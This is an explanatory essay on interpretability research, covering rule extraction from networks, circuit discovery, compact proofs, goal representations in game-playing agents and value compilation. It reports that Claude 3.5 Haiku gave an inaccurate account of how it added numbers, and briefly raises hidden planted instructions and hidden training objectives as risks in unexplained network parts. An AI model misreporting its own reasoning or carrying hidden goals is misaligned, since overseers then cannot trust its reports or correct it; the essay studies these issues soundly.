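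Such a network is easy to read, partly because it has few connections to follow. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into its second layer are so large, up to 1,000, that the units there switch fully on or off, so a reader can translate each one into an "if" statement. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights are in use and half of them are smaller than 0.08. Each unit's contribution then depends on small effects from many others, and the same unit may take part in several unrelated calculations.

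A compiled network implements a short program because its author started from one. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that in 21 transformers written by language models for language tasks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Decompiling such a network recovers a design already expressed in symbols, whereas an investigator decompiling a trained network does not know whether a short program exists.

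For some tasks there may be no program to recover. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without seeing any of the images. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of every digit gave 82.0%. A trained network of the same size and shape reached 96.7%, so it must rely on regularities in the images that Astra's design left out.

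## Behaviour that has no short description

Most extraction methods assume that a few rules about things people have words for can describe what a network does. This may be false for a network that recognises handwritten digits, but few people would expect a short program to describe handwriting. Arithmetic and board games are fairer tests of the assumption, because people have already written short procedures for both.

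### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, a few attention heads move the numbers to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get most problems right.

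Each important unit typically responds to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No unit does the subtraction alone, but together they can identify the answer. In a simplified example, one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers below 165. 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

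The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to some type of pattern. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Some accuracy remained partly because the model also uses other types of unit on each problem. Problems the model got wrong had more matching units on average than problems it got right, so a lack of matching units did not explain its mistakes. However, the matching units gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

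"Add the two numbers" is still a good behavioural rule for such a model, and its fidelity equals the model's accuracy. But it doesn't describe how the model reaches its answers or which problems it gets wrong. To predict the mistakes, an investigator would need to know how strongly thousands of units respond to each problem. The heuristics are far more compact than a table of the roughly 500,000 additions with a sum of at most 1,000, but they are still not a short list of rules.

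These findings have two limits. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of pattern themselves, so the models may divide up the problems differently. The models also process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. A model that processes digits separately might learn something closer to the schoolbook method.

### Othello by local patterns

The Othello network seems to work in a similar way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes a unit that is active when a player has just moved to A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The unit pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Because it activates regardless of who owns the discs on B4 and C4, it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct these errors.

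A move in Othello is legal if the discs form one of 1,036 patterns. For about 75% of these patterns, researchers found a unit in one of three later layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly, often along with other patterns that allow the same move. Switching off such a unit usually changed the probability of that move by a percentage point or two, so each unit seems to be one of many that influence the move. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

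Later work has not settled this question. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, but this result shows what the models represent, not the rules they use to work it out. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes how discs are flipped with a family of rules that share one template. Each rule specifies a direction, the number of discs to flip, and the disc at the end of the line. Such a family has a short description even if the network stores every rule separately, so a large collection of heuristics may be more compressible than it looks.

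### Attribution graphs and 36 + 59

Anthropic researchers later examined addition in a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs, which are maps of how a model's internal features influence one another while it processes one prompt. The method has five steps:

1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. Theirs had 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder.
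2. Run the substitute on a prompt, keeping the original model's attention patterns. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the substitute's activations and the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, and remove those that contribute little.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Suppress or replace a group in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

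For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths, neither of which carries a one. One estimates the sum. The other determines the last digit, using a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. If the first path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only candidate ending in 5.

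The last-digit feature also helps the model outside arithmetic problems, for example when it predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This part of the model's ability can be written as a readable table with one entry for each of the 100 pairs of last digits. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition remains unexplained.

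When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, then adding the tens. This method is correct, but the model had not used it. An investigator who accepted the explanation would have a rule that closely matches the model's outputs but describes the wrong mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph also describes a single prompt, so turning it into a general rule takes further experiments.

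### Is there a short description to find?

An investigator may fail to find a few simple rules that describe a network's behaviour because none exist, because they are too hard to find, or because they cover only part of the behaviour. The right response depends on the reason, since better search methods can help only if there is a short description to find.

It is very hard to show that a behaviour has no short description. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary output. A failed search for a short description may also reflect only the investigator's choice of concepts. Very small networks offer some evidence, because investigators can study every weight.

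The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, in January 2026. It includes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC wanted to deduce each network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. For a network with ten weights, a handful of calculations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which matched the measured rate. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432.

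In the 432-weight network, the researchers could explain five of the 16 units, including one that approximately stores the largest number seen up to two steps earlier. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the researchers could not explain them this way. Hilton still presented the collection as uninterpreted in an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. Nobody has found a short description from which a person can work out why the network succeeds as often as it does, even though a list of 432 numbers is already short for a computer.

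### The cost of finding a circuit

Suppose a short description does exist as a small circuit, meaning a subset of the network's units that gives the same output as the whole network. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁹⁰, so nobody could test them all.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that deciding whether a network has a circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder still. The problem remains hard even if the network has few layers, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

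Investigators can quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains at least one unit whose removal would break it but may also contain many useless ones. They put the units in order and use binary search to find a point where adding the next unit makes the circuit work. With 1,000 units, this takes about ten tests.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show how a more thorough search can still miss a smaller circuit. The network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output b. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its six signals are 1. The first signal is b, and the second and third are both a. A circuit of these three signals works because the two copies of a cancel out. Removing any one signal breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one at a time would stop there. But removing both copies of a leaves a working circuit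 with a single signal.

Adolfi and colleagues' results concern the worst case. Trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. The single-input version of the problem can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. The theorems are therefore no reason to abandon the search in a particular network, but they mean that a failed search is weak evidence that no small circuit exists.

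### Measuring a partial explanation by proof

If a description covers only part of a network's behaviour, investigators need to know how much. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose to measure this by proving that the network reaches some level of accuracy. The better investigators understand the network, the shorter the proof of a given accuracy can be.

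One study trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' method is easy to describe. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give the number one below it, and then copy what they attend to.

An investigator can prove a network's exact accuracy without understanding it, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible input sequences. An explanation lets the proof skip some of these sequences, but the proof must then assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

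| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it checks every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, with cruder handling of parts that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 70.2% is the highest accuracy that the explanation, used in this way, can guarantee. It does not mean that the network departs from the explanation on 30% of sequences, since the network's actual accuracy is still 99.9%. The last two rows show that using a detail about the network can double the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

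Small errors are the main obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the approach to networks with many layers and bounds the error after layer l by

εₗ ≤ Kεₗ₋₁ + eₗ

where K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and eₗ is the new error that the explanation introduces at that layer. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10.2, roughly a thousand times the error from one layer. In practice the errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason that a person could understand. If they are right, part of why a network works has no short description even when its main method does.

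Later proofs have done best on networks with a clear mathematical structure. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. Results for language models are much weaker. *Interactions between crosscoder features* studies a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Its method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. One reason is that features interact. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a unit's total input from features.

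### Does generalisation favour simple mechanisms?

One argument for expecting short descriptions is that networks which handle new cases well must have learned something simple. A network that memorised its training examples would fail on new ones, and a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one to hold beyond the examples it was learned from. Some evidence supports this. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) have learned compact mathematical algorithms, and transformers that work on longer inputs than those they were trained on are often easier to decompile.

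The argument rules out a plain table of answers, but not a large collection of partial rules. In games it has never seen, the Othello network's top choice is an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time, and its heuristics seem to be enough for this. More training does not necessarily replace heuristics with an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues followed the language model Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. It already used mainly heuristics for arithmetic at step 23,000, and it gradually settled on its final set of them.

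Training can also miss a simple solution that the network could represent. ARC found that setting all the weights of its ten-weight network to 1 or −1 gives perfect accuracy, but training had only come close. ARC also designed a 22-unit network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy on the task where the 432-weight network, which has 16 units, reaches 95.3%.

A task that is simple for a person may also be complicated for a transformer. A person can follow an Othello game by updating the board after each move. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and when it processes a move it can't feed the finished board from the previous move back into its early layers. Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggest that using many local rules may be close to the best method this design allows. Generalisation is therefore good evidence that a network has picked up regularities, but weak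 evidence that they are few or that people would recognise them.

### What the unexplained remainder can hide

An incomplete extraction may be good enough if the part it leaves out makes little difference. Researchers usually judge this by averaging over test inputs, which can miss rare situations, as random tests of fidelity can. If the omitted part changes a model's answer once in ten million requests, it will do so about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million requests daily.

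When the extracted rules leave part of the network unexplained, the investigator doesn't know which situations activate that part or what the network does in them. It might make a harmless spelling mistake, or it might follow a hidden instruction planted during training. Small error nodes in one attribution graph don't settle this, because the same unexplained components may have a large effect on another prompt. A planning program that uses the extracted rules to predict the network will assign its predictions the same confidence in these situations as in ordinary ones.

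Hadad and colleagues found that, in small image networks, circuits that matched the full network on sample images could stop matching after tiny changes to those images. They instead used software that proves a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's output for every image in a small region. Such a proof covers infinitely many images but doesn't apply outside that region.

Compact proofs can show which inputs the explanation doesn't cover. The 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 sequences uncertified, and an investigator could run the network on each of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

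ARC hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, even without a complete explanation of the model's behaviour. Under its plan, researchers would then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on an early part of this work, reports that methods that use a model's internals beat simple random sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Such an estimate could show developers that a model is unsafe to use, but it would not supply the missing rule.

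## What counts as a goal inside a network

Even a complete list of a network's behavioural rules might not reveal its goals. Researchers use "goal" to mean several different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an agent that illustrates the problem. Lauro Langosco and others trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to rewards more likely. The agent was rewarded for each box it opened, and each box required one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In later tests there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

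### Four senses of "goal"

The agent in this example was rewarded for opening boxes. The reward is part of the training procedure, and the trained network need not contain any record of it, although people often call it the agent's goal. The agent's behaviour tended to produce a large collection of keys, so that outcome is its contextual goal, in the same sense that not being surprised is the forest creature's.

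An observer may also ascribe a goal to a system because doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an approach that Daniel Dennett defended. The ascribed goal can differ from the usual outcome. A weak chess program loses nearly every game against a grandmaster, but an observer will predict its moves much better by assuming that it aims to win than by assuming that it aims to lose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a measure based on this idea, which rates an agent as more goal-directed the better an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is maximising some score. Such ascriptions, like attempts to infer a reward from behaviour, do not depend on what is inside the agent.

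The surplus keys do not show whether the agent also had a goal representation, an internal state that an investigator could change to give it a different target. The agent might have stored a target like "get keys" in such a state, or it might only have had a habit of walking towards any key in view.

Ngo and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call planning towards internally represented goals. The system must consistently choose its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the system favours. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, does this with two learned models, one that predicts the results of actions and one that predicts the reward in each state. It simulates many sequences of actions with the first model and uses the reward model to choose among them. If the reward model were systematically wrong, improving the first model could make matters worse, because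 the agent would become better at reaching the wrong outcome. An investigator looking for PlaNet's goal would study the reward model, but most trained networks have no such labelled parts.

### The retargeting test

To test whether a state represents a goal, an investigator changes it and checks whether the system competently pursues the new target. The system should reach the target from different starting points, get around obstacles, and take routes it would not otherwise take. The change in route matters because a system that already tends to move right will often reach a target on the right even if the edit has done very little.

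A change of direction is not enough to pass the test. Suppose a taxi driver is heading for the station. Someone could change the driver's destination to the airport, alter the planned route, or move the station on the driver's map. Each change would make the taxi turn somewhere else, but only the first would give the driver a new goal. A driver with an altered route still wants to reach the station, and will probably replan after noticing the mistake. Changing the map could send the driver anywhere in the city, but only by making the driver believe the station was there.

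*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) includes an experiment similar to the altered map. Its agents receive a goal as an input and learn to move towards states whose internal representation resembles the goal's. The researchers kept the goal fixed and changed only which places resembled it. When they gave one patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into it, even on runs where it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent found other routes.

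### The maze and the cheese

The best-known search for a goal representation used a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and others had trained to guide a virtual mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it by and headed for the top right.

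In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first measured the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separated at a junction. The mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and a formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. It was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the corner or to the junction. Distance from the junction mattered both along the path and in a straight line. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that simply maximises reward, since the mouse cannot walk through walls. It would matter if the sight of nearby cheese triggered a contextual behaviour.

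Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven with positive values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The eleven channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

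Next, the researchers chose a place in the maze and set the matching activation in one of these channels to +5.5. This changed one of 32,768 activations, but the mouse often went to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese.

The edit was less reliable the farther the chosen square was from the mouse's usual path from the bottom left to the top right. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of a correct step on the direct path to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.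 When they copied the eleven channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations at the mouse's starting point with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector throughout the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Adding it had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, whereas a general attraction to cheese would not depend on where the cheese was. The team's original post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, suggests that subtracting the vector acts as a "nothing to see here" signal. Adding it would then do nothing because the network already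 detects the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as goal representations. But their edits only made the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, which is like moving the station on the map in the taxi example. The edits did not make it seek a different kind of object. The researchers also did not find everything that drives the mouse. They found a vector that drew it further into the top-right corner, but subtracting this vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there. In some mazes, the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

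### Several keys in a fixed order

A maze with only one kind of object is poorly suited to studying how a network changes targets, so later experiments used Heist, a game in which an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network and placed each object in turn at the end of the same corridor. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels, and the researchers found no separate channels for the different objects.

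In a test maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it collected the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way through the maze, so the edits had not simply disrupted its movements.

The activations seem to record how far the game has progressed. They are strongly negative in areas that the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Adding a constant may therefore make the game look as if the blue key were already gone, though this does not explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key. In another test, the researchers set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the maze, and the agent always went to the remaining arm. It still avoided the three zeroed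 arms when they shuffled the objects.

Adding a constant changed which object the agent sought, not just where an object was on the map. But the choice was limited to the stages of a familiar sequence. No constant in that layer sent the agent to the gem in more than 3% of trials, although an edit to the first layer sent it there in 50%. Most of the results also come from a single network at one point in its training.

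### How a Sokoban network plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must move boxes onto targets and can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network plans its moves in this game. The network's designers did not build in a planning procedure. They trained it with a reward of 10 points for solving a level, a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, and a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

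The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the squares of the level. The network updates the channels with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies identically at every square.

Of the 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", which store future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will later move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

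It builds a plan as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the player mark a few possible moves next to them.
2. Other kernels extend these moves into paths, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which stop paths from running through them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the kernels that extended it spread the negative values back along it. This weakens the path until an alternative can replace it.
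5. If two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.
6. Further channels pick out the planned move at the player's current square, and the network makes that move.

To test the fourth step, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level in which the path back from the target runs into a wall. Normally the network abandons this path and finds another. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this change in similar situations from 512 levels. This change stopped the network from weakening the path in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

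The path channels account for most of the planning. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the number of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also don't know how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They found the main structures in four other networks of the same design, but did not study other designs.

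The researchers' explanation helped them fix one of the network's failures. The network had trained on 10 × 10 levels and failed on a 40 × 40 test level because the activations faded along the longer paths. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the channels by 1.2, the network solved the level.

### A plan without an editable goal

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels also act as a measure of value, since the network chooses paths with higher values. Unlike the training reward, which penalises every step, these values do not fall as a path gets longer. The network usually chooses a short path because it connects a box to a target sooner. In one test, the researchers gave the network two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one. Someone who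 took the training reward to be its goal would have predicted the shorter one.

Even this detailed account does not identify a goal that an investigator could change. Paths connect to targets because kernels in the network's weights start paths there. Editing the path channels changes a box's route, but the researchers did not find an activation that represents "put boxes on targets" and could be switched to "put boxes in corners".

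Earlier experiments on the same network also point to a plan rather than an editable goal. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used probes to find directions in the activations and pushed the activations along them. They counted an edit as successful if it could produce at least one of the possible alternatives. Edits to the direction a box would move succeeded in 82.5% of cases, compared with 13.2% for edits to which target the network would fill next and 15.1% for edits to which box it would move next.

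When the researchers stopped pushing the network towards a bad plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that. A taxi driver whose route had been altered would do the same. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) likewise made a Sokoban agent plan and follow a longer route, without changing what counted as solving the level.

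### Reflexes in Craftax

In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush later looked for a goal that an investigator could change. Bush explained that Sokoban is unsuitable for this and instead trained an agent with about five million weights on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Its players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, so an agent might need to switch between many goals.

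Probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes that used only the raw game observation did just as well. A player's surroundings and possessions often make the next step obvious. Pushing the activations along the directions found by the probes did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Bush then looked for goals in the weights. Bush trained copies of the agent further with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, and a penalty that kept the changes to their weights small. Bush then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough for it to do as well at the new task as the retrained copy.

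Bush interprets these results as evidence of "goal-conditioned reflexes" that investigators can at least partly redirect, but not of long-range reasoning that could be aimed at a new target. Extra training on cows probably strengthens habits that help with killing cows. Each new goal also requires its own training, so the transfers show that changing a few weights is enough to change what the agent pursues, but not that the original agent had a place where it stored its current goal.

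### Subgoals in new orders

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with networks that imitate other agents. These agents visited coloured places in a set order, some on a grid and others as four-legged robots in a physics simulator. The networks learned to predict the agents' actions without being told the order. To do this well, they had to infer where an agent was heading.

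Probes could read the current subgoal from the grid network's activations, and did so better as the agent's movements revealed more about it. The researchers then inserted an adjustable component between two layers, which changes the activations e according to

e ← e + Ue

where U is a table of weights. They trained one table for each subgoal and left the rest of the network unchanged. By switching on the tables in the right order, they got the networks to complete new tasks with a high success rate. These tasks had more subgoals than those in training and combined them in new orders.

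This experiment comes closer than the others to passing the retargeting test. A table for one colour has to work wherever that colour is and wherever the walls are, so it cannot simply encode a route or a location. But the researchers trained the tables on labelled examples of skilled behaviour, so some of the skill may have come from the tables rather than the networks. Training had also covered every subgoal, and the researchers decided when to switch between them. They later trained a second network to find suitable tables and switch between them without labels.

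Probes could read a subgoal well from the middle of the network to the end, but the tables were best at changing it in the middle layers. The later layers may still contain the subgoal after the network has begun to translate it into individual actions.

### A language model in a grid world

Language models receive many of their goals in words. Arghal and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, handles one such goal. Each prompt showed a text grid, 7 to 15 squares wide, with symbols for the walls, the agent and the goal, and asked the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

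The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more obstacles. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square" is a useful goal to ascribe to the model, but it does not predict all of the model's behaviour.

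The researchers next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before the model began to reason in text. A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe identified only 39.1% on the same grids, so the more flexible probe may have computed part of the map itself rather than reading it from the activations. The reconstructed maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the probe's top prediction was on average less than two squares from the goal's true position. The maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

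These maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these moves may match the reconstructed grid by chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal on an open grid. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed one.

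Another set of probes tested for plans. The best one predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.5% after it. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because paths often continue in the same direction for several steps.

Interventions did not reveal where the model stores this information. The researchers copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them in any one of the three layers tested never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them in all layers at once always changed it, but for the part of the prompt that contains the grid, this is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. The researchers therefore recovered an approximate location for the goal and traces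 of a plan, but found no state they could edit to give the model a new target.

### Where a goal can be found

The table shows what the main experiments recovered, judged by the retargeting test.

| System | What investigators changed or read | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Maze mouse | Activations that track the cheese | The location of an object |
| Heist agent | The overall level of activations in a layer | A choice between objects in a familiar sequence |
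| Sokoban network | Path channels | A plan |
| Craftax agent | Weights from retrained copies | Reflexes tied to particular goals |
| Kobayashi and colleagues' networks | Activations, through a trained table for each subgoal | Subgoals, with some help from the tables |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Activations, read by probes | An approximate goal location and traces of a plan |

The differences may reflect what each system had to learn. The Sokoban network always has to put boxes on targets, so it did not need to learn to store this aim in a changeable state. The networks that imitated other agents had to track subgoals that changed within a single run, and a changeable state is useful for that. If this explanation is right, a system can fail the retargeting test and still reliably pursue an outcome, because the outcome is built into its weights. Investigators would then have to recover the goal from the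 rules that serve it, as they can for the Sokoban network by following the kernels that start paths at targets.

Each prompt can give a language model a new goal, so the model must encode the current goal somehow. The results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that this information may be spread over many layers. Training can also give a model hidden objectives that the prompt never mentions. These may be even harder to locate, because investigators cannot vary them through the prompt and watch which activations change.

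## Whether many contextual goals add up to one statement

Even a complete list of a network's contextual goals might not be enough to predict what it will do. Suppose the forest creature has two such goals, avoiding predators and staying near prey. A valley full of deer also attracts wolves, so the two goals favour different places to sleep. To predict where the creature will sleep, we also need to know when each goal applies, how strong it is, and what happens when the two conflict.

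In Ruthenis's model, this information is in the channel that carries how strongly each heuristic favours its action. A heuristic usually becomes stronger the further the world is from its target, but heuristics can have different scales. If one ranged from 0 to 10 and another from 30 to 500, the second would always override the first. A list of goals without these scales would make the two look equally important.

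### Value compilation

*Value Formation* argues that a capable agent would reduce its list to one goal, or at least to a few. Ruthenis calls this "value compilation" and describes it roughly as follows:

1. The agent has already used its habits as evidence of contextual goals. It now treats those goals as evidence of broader ones.
2. If several goals together keep some further variable near a particular value, the agent adopts that value as its goal and drops the originals.
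3. If it can't find such a variable, it keeps the goals separate and uses their strengths to settle conflicts.
4. It repeats this until one goal remains, or a short list that it can't reduce further.

For example, the creature might want to avoid ambushes, escape from fights it can't win, and live where there is prey. It could conclude that all three serve the goal of staying alive. Step 2 can change behaviour a lot. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. If he decides that what he really values is status, he will happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

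Goals that conflict may still be compatible at a deeper level. Someone who wants both to smoke and to be healthy might find that they want to smoke in order to relax and feel cool. A stylish fidget toy might then satisfy those desires without harming their health.

Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect compilation. If different goals take turns controlling an agent, its plans will undo one another, and others can exploit it through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it worse off. Checking a long list of goals before every action is slow. A unified goal should also transfer better to unfamiliar places. For example, someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences could make moral judgements in an alien society, where knowing only the customs of a small community would not be enough. Finally, training might directly favour agents that combine their goals, because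 no single contextual goal is a good guide to reward.

Resolving conflicts between plans requires consistent priorities, which fixed weights on the goals could provide without merging them. The argument about unfamiliar places is a better reason to merge the goals, but only if the agent finds the right broader goal.

Ruthenis accepts that the same reactions may lead to different conclusions. Suppose you enjoy looking at spiders and learning about them, but panic when one is near. If you live where spiders are rare, you may conclude that you like spiders, and later add "but only from a distance" when you move somewhere with more of them. If you had met many spiders from the start, you might instead have decided that they are interesting but frightening. An investigator who knew all three reactions would also need to know the order of your experiences to predict your conclusion. Ruthenis suggests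 that this order may matter less for an AI system whose weights no longer change, because it could return to its original heuristics and correct a conclusion that combined them badly.

### Diamonds and ice cream

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questioned much of this in a discussion of the essay. He thinks of an agent's motivations as "shards", parts that training shaped to influence decisions in particular situations. He asked what compilation would mean for a network with one shard for seeking diamonds and another for seeking ice cream.

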